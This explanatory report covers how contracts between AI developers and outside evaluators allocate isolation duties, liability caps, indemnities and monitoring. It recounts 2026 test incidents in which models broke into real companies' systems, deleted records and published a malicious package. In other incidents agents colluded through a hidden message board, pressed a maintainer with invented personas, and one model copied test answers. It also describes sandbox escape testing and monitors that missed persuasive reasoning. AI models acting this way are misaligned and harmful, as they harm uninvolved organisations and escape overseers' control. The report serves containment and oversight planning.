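# Risk allocation in contracts with outside AI evaluators: isolation duties, warranties, indemnities, liability caps and notice

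## What does a company agree to when it hires an outside AI evaluator?

Companies that build AI models (developers) often pay outside organisations to test a model before the public can use it. The evaluator may be a specialist firm, a nonprofit or a public institute. The contract covers the work and the fee, but it also has to settle who is responsible for keeping the model inside the test environment, who must report it if the model gets out, and who pays. These questions became practical in 2026, when several models under test reached the open internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing.

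The client is whoever hires the evaluator. This is usually the developer, but a company that deploys somebody else's model may also commission tests. An outsider is a person or organisation that is harmed by a test and has no contract with the client or the evaluator. Lawyers would normally write "third party", but in the AI industry that phrase often means the evaluator.

### What evaluators do

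The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can check the developer's own tests, run tests they design themselves, or provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity. The risks differ considerably among these uses. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results but did not repeat the experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A contract with an assessor who only reads documents needs strict confidentiality terms and little else, but it has to settle harder questions if the assessor runs the model.

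Red-teamers attack a model or its safeguards as a malicious user might. Benchmarking firms give it a fixed set of tasks and score the results so developers can compare models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A chatbot can do little during a test except produce text, but newer models act as agents. They run commands, write files and open network connections on a scale too large for anyone to watch by eye. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for the leading developers, typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release and has about 48 to 72 hours to deliver, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

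A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine on the network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method. Because the model is told to attack something, whether the attack is a good result or a crime depends only on which machine it attacks. It is therefore important that the parties agree on the scope, which defines the targets the model may attack, the actions it may take and the network boundaries it must stay within.

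Evaluators often run these tests with reduced safeguards. The public versions of Anthropic's models ship with classifiers, programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. An evaluator who left them on would learn how good the classifiers are but little about what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) likewise lowers safeguards in some cyber tests to measure underlying capability. Some tests remove more safeguards than others. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" model also lacks safety training and will answer any request, including a harmful one. OpenAI has given such models to outside experts assessing biological risk.

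When a model is tested without safeguards, the contract has to rely on containment to prevent harm that the safeguards would otherwise help prevent. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only with appropriate containment, and believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in those incidents.

### Who controls the network

In one arrangement, the evaluator runs its own sandbox, a set of computers and a network meant to have no connection to real systems. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator reaches it over an API, an interface through which programs exchange requests and replies. When the model replies with a command, the evaluator's software runs it inside the sandbox and sends the output back as the model's next input. Anything the model does on a network therefore comes from the evaluator's machines and passes through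 the evaluator's firewall. The developer can read the traffic through its own API, unless it has agreed to keep no data, as OpenAI does for some evaluators, but it cannot directly see the sandbox's other connections. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, ordinary customers who host their own sandboxes also control outgoing traffic, and Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox image.

The client and evaluator may also each build part of the test, so that each knows only part of the setup. In the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection. Only the firm running the environment could close that connection and make the prompt true.

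The evaluator may instead work inside the developer's systems. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research staff later did the same at OpenAI. Because the developer owns the network and the logs and can cut off access at will, the evaluator can hardly promise that the network is isolated, but it can promise to stay within the access it has received. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a US government testing agreement, sets a similar limit by ruling out administrator rights over the provider's systems.

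Commercial red-teaming firms often attack a customer's live product. Superagent (2026), for example, sends automated attackers against a customer's working AI system through its chat, voice or web interface. These jobs may not involve a sandbox, and the evaluator's main worry is whether the customer had the right to authorise the attack.

### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 to test a model. The model escapes the test environment and damages a hospital's database, and the hospital wins $3 million from the developer.

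A representation is a statement of fact on which the other side relies. For example, the evaluator might state on signing that its test network has no route to the internet. A warranty is a promise that a fact is or will remain true, so the evaluator might warrant that the network will have no such route throughout the test. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something, such as checking the firewall before every run. Contract drafters often use the three terms together. In Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), the standard terms of another red-teaming firm, the customer "represents, warrants, and covenants" that it will use the service lawfully. The differences still matter when something goes wrong, because a network sealed on the day of signing may not be sealed in week six, and an evaluator may be able to vouch for its isolation at only one of those times.

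An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses, often including claims by outsiders and the cost of defending them. In the example, the evaluator would pay the developer's lawyers and reimburse the $3 million. Under Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a published form for the company's suppliers, only the supplier gives an indemnity. It covers outsiders' claims arising from the supplier's negligence or breach of warranty, among other causes.

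A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other under the contract. For example, a cap might limit what an evaluator owes the developer to the evaluator's $200,000 fee. Anthropic's form caps each side's liability at the total amounts paid and payable under the agreement. Mindgard caps only its own liability, at twelve months' fees. Superagent caps both sides' liability at twelve months' fees or $500, whichever is greater. These caps are based on the price of the work, regardless of how much damage a model could do. If an evaluator works unpaid, as some of OpenAI's assessors choose to, a cap equal to the fee would be zero.

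A carve-out is a kind of loss or conduct that the cap does not cover. For example, the parties might agree that the evaluator's liability is uncapped if it deliberately switches off the monitoring. A super-cap is a second, higher cap for a named risk, such as $1 million for any loss from a model leaving the sandbox. None of the three published forms has a super-cap.

An exclusion of consequential loss rules out liability for certain knock-on losses, regardless of the cap. For example, the evaluator might have to pay to rebuild the developer's damaged server, but not for sales lost because the launch was two months late. Under Anthropic's form, neither side can normally recover lost revenue or profits from the other.

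Small changes in these terms shift large sums between the developer and the evaluator. If the evaluator is at fault and the ordinary cap applies, the evaluator reimburses $200,000 and the developer bears the other $2.8 million. With the super-cap, the developer bears $2 million. If the contract has an indemnity and exempts it from the cap, as Anthropic's form does, the evaluator owes the full $3 million, which may be more than it has. These terms do not bind the hospital, because it did not sign the contract.

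### Where the isolation terms go

The parties usually split their contract into several documents. A master agreement holds the legal terms that stay the same from job to job, including the indemnity and the liability cap. A statement of work, or order form, describes one job and gives its price and dates. Technical schedules or attachments hold the details that engineers need. The *Master Terms* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, follow this pattern by combining general terms and schedules, a data processing addendum, order forms and product-specific terms into one agreement.

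An isolation duty is a promise to keep the evaluation environment cut off from everything outside the agreed scope. It usually belongs in a technical schedule, mainly because its content changes with the test. Some exercises may be unrealistic without internet access, for example, while others need none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests what such a schedule would contain. It sets out what the company now asks of partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection goes to the model's API. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Each prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and a monitor that is given the scope ends any run that breaks it. Lawyers could not sensibly renegotiate a master agreement around these details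 for every test, especially with a 48-hour turnaround. Writing the details down also exposes mismatched assumptions, and Irregular now plans to document each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers.

A schedule works only if the master agreement gives it force, and the supplier's liability for breaching an isolation duty can depend on which document contains it. In Anthropic's supplier form, the master agreement overrides a conflicting statement of work unless the statement of work refers to the particular term and expressly replaces it. Mindgard ranks its order forms in the same way. Anthropic's privacy and security attachment, however, overrides the master agreement, and breach of the attachment falls outside the liability cap. The form has no term on keeping a model contained, but if the parties added one to the attachment, a breach would expose the supplier to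 unlimited liability. The same term in the statement of work would ordinarily leave the supplier's liability capped, except where a third party's claim triggered the indemnity.

Anthropic's form allows amendments only in a signed document that expressly amends the agreement, so an engineer's message saying "go ahead and open the connection" would probably not amend it. Parties who expect to adjust the network during a test can name who on each side may approve changes, and keep those approvals with the schedule.

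### What is public

Very few of these contracts are public. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality. An assessor may publish noncommercial research once OpenAI has approved it in writing. One excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, which partly explains why so little is known about the rest. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, announced that it had advised METR on negotiating the agreements for a risk assessment covering four large developers, but did not disclose what the agreements contained. Anthropic has disclosed a little about METR's investigation of its incidents, including an initial term of eight weeks.

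Government purchasing records are of limited help because award notices don't include liability terms, which would be in the contract documents. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) is the award notice for a £5 million contract to support the UK's AI Security Institute. It names the winner, Rethink Priorities UK, out of 18 bidders, and gives the weight of each award criterion (70% quality, 20% price, 10% social value). DSIT has also published a notice for *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. The EU's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for outside help in assessing AI risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

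That leaves the published standard forms, which need to be read with care. Anthropic's is for suppliers in general, and it is not publicly known whether its evaluators sign it. Mindgard and Superagent wrote theirs for testing a customer's own AI systems. Each form favours the company that wrote it. Anthropic's requires the supplier to indemnify Anthropic, while the two red-teaming firms' forms require the customer to indemnify them if testing reaches systems without permission. These are opening positions, and a large developer or a sought-after evaluator may well negotiate different terms. General templates such as IPO's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) cover the purchase of AI services, where the usual concern is what the customer does with the output.

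Incident reports and published partner requirements are better evidence of what goes wrong and what developers now ask for, but they don't show who pays. Anthropic, for instance, has published no penalty for ignoring its requirements. The nearest model for dividing financial liability is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own computers under written rules of engagement. Lawyers have long experience with those contracts, but they fit model evaluations imperfectly. A penetration tester attacks real systems with their owner's permission, whereas in a sandboxed model evaluation the attacker is usually the client's own product, the targets are supposed to be fictional, and the owner of any real system the model reaches has not given permission.

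## What did the 2026 testing incidents show about who controls which risk?

In 2026, models under test got into real systems in three ways. In tests that Irregular ran for four developers, an internet connection that should have been closed was open. In a test that OpenAI ran on its own network, the models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluator had opened the connection on purpose. A single clause on "containment failure" would fit these cases badly, because a different organisation could have prevented each one.

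### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by searching records of past evaluations. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, in six runs, all involving Irregular's evaluation environment. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

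Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company created by Irregular. The company's name happened to match a real company's web domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records.

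In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. According to Anthropic, the model had no information that this company existed when it published the package, so a list of forbidden targets would not have protected the company.

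In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious. The four incidents occurred in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

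### The other developers

OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had done something similar, and it published an account on 4 August. The models had again been told there was no internet access, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. One model broke into the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

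Meta has said less. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed the outside company's internal systems, but Meta has not confirmed this, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. On 6 August, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta had promised a full retrospective. Meta appears not to have published one by early December.

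Google was the last of the four developers to confirm an incident, saying in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' incidents were part of the same issue, and said it had told the developers in late July.

Irregular has not published a total. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company declined on 7 August to say whether it had other affected clients. A week later Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came five weeks after that. Irregular's account establishes that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. The site's owner may therefore have been harmed by more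 than one developer's model, all through one evaluator's network.

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration?

Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a misunderstanding with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations have different consequences for a contract. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas of what the environment was meant to be, while a misconfiguration alone would mean that they agreed it should be offline and somebody set it up wrongly.

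Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. His account places the error in Irregular's part of the setup. It is still not publicly known whether any document required the environment to be offline. If one did, Irregular failed to deliver what it had promised; otherwise, Anthropic wrote its prompt on an assumption that it had never put in the contract.

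In August Irregular put more emphasis on the company name. It normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found three possible explanations in Irregular's post: human oversight, a domain too obscure to spot, or a matching domain registered after the test was built. He told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, that only one of them could be the actual cause. Irregular proposed rechecking names before each run, among other remedies, but this would directly address only a domain registered later.

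The matching name explains only some of the incidents. Irregular describes a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents used a different one. The PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets depended on the open connection, not on a matching name. Without that connection, the matching name would have been harmless too.

The companies also describe the prompt differently. Irregular says it gave the model the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says it set no limits on where to look for the flag. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can identify a target without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

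Control over the test was therefore split. Irregular chose the fictional company and ran the machines and their network. Anthropic wrote the prompt, supplied the model and decided which safeguards to remove. Anthropic held transcripts of Claude's actions and reasoning, and Irregular held logs of the environment. Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught the problem by reviewing these records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that doesn't settle which company would pay a claim.

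Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because ordinary monitoring tools are of little use when the model is supposed to be attacking something. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed, telling The Record that this was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing. Irregular also runs so many simulations that even a low rate could produce regular incidents. At 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations per release could expect about one incident every two releases.

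### Anthropic's second explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a fault in how the model behaves). It had told the models they had no internet access and asked them to attack something, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

On 9 September Anthropic revised this view. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly, by continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

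The main evidence came from rerunning the models. Researchers edited the information available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from chosen points in its transcript. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model that had originally stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

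Anthropic also built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The September account deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's interest, attributing to Anthropic's own product part of the cause that had been placed on the evaluator's network. Irregular had argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly secured that most frontier models could have broken in. That argument is about ability, whereas Anthropic's experiments concern restraint, in which its models differed considerably.

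Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated environment. By its account, harm required both an open connection, which Irregular controlled, and a model that would use it, which Anthropic's training produced. A contract that made payment depend on who caused the incident might have led to a different result in September than in July.

An independent investigation could settle some of this, but METR appears not to have published its review of the Claude incidents by early December, so the public explanation still comes from the two companies involved. The review's initial eight-week term would have ended in early November if it began when Anthropic announced it, although the parties can extend it. METR's other autumn publications on Anthropic deal with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's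 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### OpenAI's models escape through an approved service

OpenAI, not an outside evaluator, ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit flawed software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service for installing software packages, which OpenAI hosted but another company had written. The models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the benchmark's solutions.

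Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the models had internet access again, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

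They also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 copies of the models, running as separate agents, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report by METR and Redwood Research staff who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI responded well.

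Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI connected its models to the attack, and it said so publicly the following day.

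If an outside evaluator had run the same test, it could truthfully have promised that the models had no direct internet access, and the models would still have escaped through the flaw in another company's software. That company would normally not be a party to the evaluation contract.

A milder case also involved an approved connection. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. ComplexDiscovery reports that the list of permitted sites, intended for package maintenance, left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable, and that the model used it to copy the test answers. The copying spoiled the result but did not involve a break-in.

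### AISI leaves the connection open

AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

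In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, and no model had broken out of its sandbox.

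AISI's account suggests that the fault lay in decisions about scope. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI says that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The parties would have needed terms on what the models could do once online. A promise to keep the models off the internet would not have helped, because both the test design and AISI's usual practice called for access.

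Runs also went out of scope far more often, at about 1 in 12 compared with Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. If that had led to harm, it would have been hard to tell which developer's model caused it.

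### Who held which controls

| | Irregular's test of Claude | OpenAI's internal test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Connection left open by mistake | Unknown flaw in an approved service | Connection opened on purpose |
| Who set the task | Irregular chose the target; Anthropic wrote the prompt | OpenAI, using the ExploitGym benchmark | AISI |
| Who ran the machines | Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
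| Who removed safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI, as a trusted testing partner |
| Who held the logs | Both companies | OpenAI | AISI |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic | Hugging Face | AISI |

Irregular's tests were the only ones in which the client and the evaluator each controlled part of the setup, and they were also the ones in which the prompt and the network conflicted. OpenAI and AISI each controlled their whole setup and still had problems, but it was clearer who could have fixed them.

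In all three cases, the models also often went out of scope when they could not finish the task inside it, a pattern that a contract focused on the network would not address. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both had difficulty reaching their simulated targets. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among the 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no model had ever solved. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe, wrongly, that there was no solution within the scope.

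Impossible tasks don't fully explain the out-of-scope actions, since AISI also saw them in runs where the model had all the instructions it needed. But people can check before a run whether a task can be solved within the scope. To address unsolvable tasks, AISI is adding checks that each task is solvable by the intended route, and Anthropic now tests its models on a deliberately broken task before release. In a commercial evaluation, the evaluator that builds the scenario is usually best placed to check that the task is solvable, but it also needs to see the final prompt, which the client may have written.

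## Who should be responsible for keeping the model isolated?

An isolation duty is useful only if it falls on someone who can perform it. The evaluator usually runs the network, but the client may write the prompt, and only the developer can change the model. Keeping the model isolated therefore involves several tasks, and the contract must specify who is responsible for each one and what record will prove it was done.

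The requirements that Anthropic published on 31 August 2026 are a good starting list. They apply in full to partners that run cyber-related evaluations with their own sandboxes or agents, but not to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations on these terms and says it follows them internally too.

Anthropic wrote the list as guidance, so it needs work before it can go into a contract. Words such as "should" and "ideally" leave it unclear what is compulsory. Anthropic asks the evaluator to test the sandbox, check the task and monitor the run, but it doesn't say who verifies the network or who writes the scope into the prompt. Those were the two jobs that went wrong in Irregular's tests of Claude.

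### Turning the requirements into duties

At a minimum, the sandbox should have no internet access by default and no outside connection except to the model's API. If the evaluator runs the firewall, the evaluator should be responsible for this isolation. A log showing that every attempt to connect to outside addresses failed is better proof than a network diagram or a copy of the firewall settings, which show only what somebody intended. The log should come from a script that runs inside the sandbox and tries every available route, including any package server.

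API keys must stay outside the sandbox. A key works like a password, and the client treats any request that carries it as the evaluator's. A model that found the key could start more copies of itself, unmonitored. One solution is a small relay program outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request. The evaluator would set up the relay and be responsible for keeping the key out of the sandbox. The client issues the key, so it can restrict the key to the evaluator's network address and check its own logs for use from anywhere else.

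Somebody must verify the configuration before every evaluation, so the parties need to define "evaluation", which could mean a single run or a batch of thousands. No engineer can inspect a network thousands of times in 48 hours, but a script can repeat the connection test before each run and block the model from starting if anything outside replies. An engineer can then sign off each batch. Even a careful evaluator benefits from these checks. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations after the July incidents, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

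The evaluator must also test whether the model can break out. It first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet is off, and ideally the test takes place inside a second sandbox. Anthropic would like this testing done "at length", since an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. A contract should replace that phrase with a number of hours or attempts, and require a new test whenever the model or the sandbox changes. It should also expressly authorise the test, because the machines under attack may belong to a cloud provider whose permission the evaluator needs. As proof, the evaluator should provide the transcript and a list of the weaknesses it found and fixed. A clean result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model can't escape.

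Whoever builds the scenario should be responsible for ensuring that each task is solvable in principle. The best proof is a recording of a person or script completing the task by the intended route. The recording should be made in the final environment, because a target that worked when the engineers built the task may since have gone offline. Some tests, such as a search for undiscovered flaws in a program, have no known solution. For those, the contract could require that the model have a working way to give up. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident had no working way to do so.

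The prompt must state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the model may treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation. In Irregular's tests, the prompts from Anthropic falsely stated that the model had no internet access and did not state which systems were in scope. Whoever writes the final prompt should be responsible for this wording. The other side should approve the exact text, and the parties should keep it with the records of the run. An instruction cannot replace a closed network, because Mythos 5 usually went beyond the stated scope in Anthropic's simulated task.

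The last requirement is a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules. The monitor Anthropic built for its own evaluations checks each action before it takes effect, which matters when a single action, such as publishing a malicious package, can cause harm. The parties can show that a monitor works by triggering it with a harmless violation and recording how long the run takes to stop.

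A monitor that relies on the model's own account of events can be misled. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents. But its monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had reasoned so persuasively that the environment was simulated. A fixed rule that ends the run on any unexpected outside connection doesn't have this weakness. The live monitors' results are encouraging, but they come from incidents Anthropic already knew about, and new kinds of behaviour may be harder to catch.

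### Who owns each task

In the simplest case, the evaluator runs the environment. It builds the scenario, writes the prompt and operates the machines, while the client only supplies the model over an API. The evaluator then controls almost everything, and the client's main job is to check the evaluator's work.

| Task | Who controls it | Who verifies it | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
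| No outside connection | Evaluator | Client reviews the test results | Log of failed connection attempts from inside the sandbox |
| API keys kept outside | Evaluator | Client checks where its keys are in use | Search of the sandbox for keys; client's API log |
| Check before every evaluation | Evaluator | An engineer who did not build the environment | Dated sign-off naming the version checked |
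| Escape testing | Evaluator | Client's security staff | Transcript; list of weaknesses and fixes |
| Solvable task | Evaluator | A tester who did not write the task | Recorded solution by the intended route |
| Scope in the prompt | Evaluator | Client | Approved text of the final prompt |
| Monitoring and stopping | Evaluator | Client asks for a harmless test violation | Times of the violation, alert and stop |

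In a jointly built environment, the client might write the prompt while the evaluator builds the scenario and runs the network, as in Irregular's tests of Claude. The parties then need to split some tasks so that only one of them is responsible for each part. Monitoring is one such task because the client can read the model's output through its own API but cannot see the sandbox's other traffic.

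| Task | Who controls it | Who verifies it | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Evaluator | Client runs its own test from inside the sandbox | Log of the client's failed connection attempts |
| API keys kept outside | Evaluator | Client checks where its keys are in use | Search of the sandbox for keys; client's API log |
| Prompt matches network before every evaluation | Evaluator | The client's prompt writer | One checklist, signed by both, naming the prompt and network versions |
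| Escape testing | Evaluator | Client's security staff watch live | Transcript; list of weaknesses and fixes |
| Solvable task | Evaluator | Client, once the prompt is final | Recorded solution that obeys the final prompt |
| Scope in the prompt | Client | Evaluator compares it with the real targets and addresses | Text approved by the evaluator |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Client | Evaluator triggers a harmless violation | Times of the violation, alert and stop |
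| Monitoring network traffic | Evaluator | Client triggers a harmless violation | Times of the violation, alert and stop |

The client can do its share of the monitoring only if it is allowed to read the traffic through its API. If the client has agreed to keep no data, the parties have to decide whether it may still scan the traffic live or whether the evaluator should take over the client's share of the monitoring.

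### How joint responsibility leaves a gap

If the contract replaces these tables with one sentence saying that the parties will jointly ensure isolation, each party may do its own part sensibly without anyone comparing the prompt with the network. For example, the client's engineer might read "isolated environment" in the statement of work and write in the prompt that there is no internet access. The evaluator's engineer, meanwhile, might have left a connection open to install software, as an earlier customer wanted, and assume that the client knows.

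Something like this may have happened in Irregular's tests, since Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that either company could have caught. Under a joint duty, each side can assume before an incident that the other has checked, then say afterwards that the other was in breach. One party therefore needs to be specifically responsible for the comparison. In the second table, that party is the evaluator, which is normally the last to work on the system before a run.

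Naming one owner may lead the other side to stop paying attention. The verifier's column is meant to prevent this, but it leaves open whether the evaluator is still responsible if the client checks the network and misses the open connection. Clients will want the contract to say that their checks do not relieve the evaluator of its duty. Evaluators will reply that a client should not approve a setup and then sue over it. A fair compromise is to keep the owner responsible, except for a problem that was plain from the record the verifier signed. The owner also needs a right to information, because an evaluator cannot confirm that the prompt matches the network if the client changes the prompt an hour before the run.

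### A promised result or reasonable care

The parties can write each duty as a duty of result or a duty of reasonable care. Under a duty of result, the owner promises an outcome and is in breach if it doesn't achieve it, however careful it was. Under a duty of reasonable care, the owner promises to work as competently as a specialist should. If the model gets out, the client has to show that a competent specialist would have prevented it.

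> A clause imposing a duty of result could read, "The Evaluator shall ensure that, during every run, the Evaluation Environment has no outside connection except to the Model API and any destination listed in an Approved Exception."

> A duty of care clause could read, "The Evaluator shall use the skill and care reasonably expected of a specialist in testing AI models capable of hacking to prevent, detect and stop any attempt by the Model to leave the Evaluation Environment."

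The open connection in Irregular's environment would have breached the duty of result as soon as a run began, even if the model had never used it. A breach of the duty of care would have been more open to dispute. The client could argue that a check of every internet path would probably have exposed the connection. The evaluator could answer that the client also missed it, despite having transcripts that showed it.

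A duty of result would look harsher if an outside evaluator had been running the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluator would arguably have breached that duty because of an unknown flaw in another company's package software. Under a duty of care, the flaw itself would probably not have put the evaluator in breach, but restarting the tests without understanding the earlier warning signs might have.

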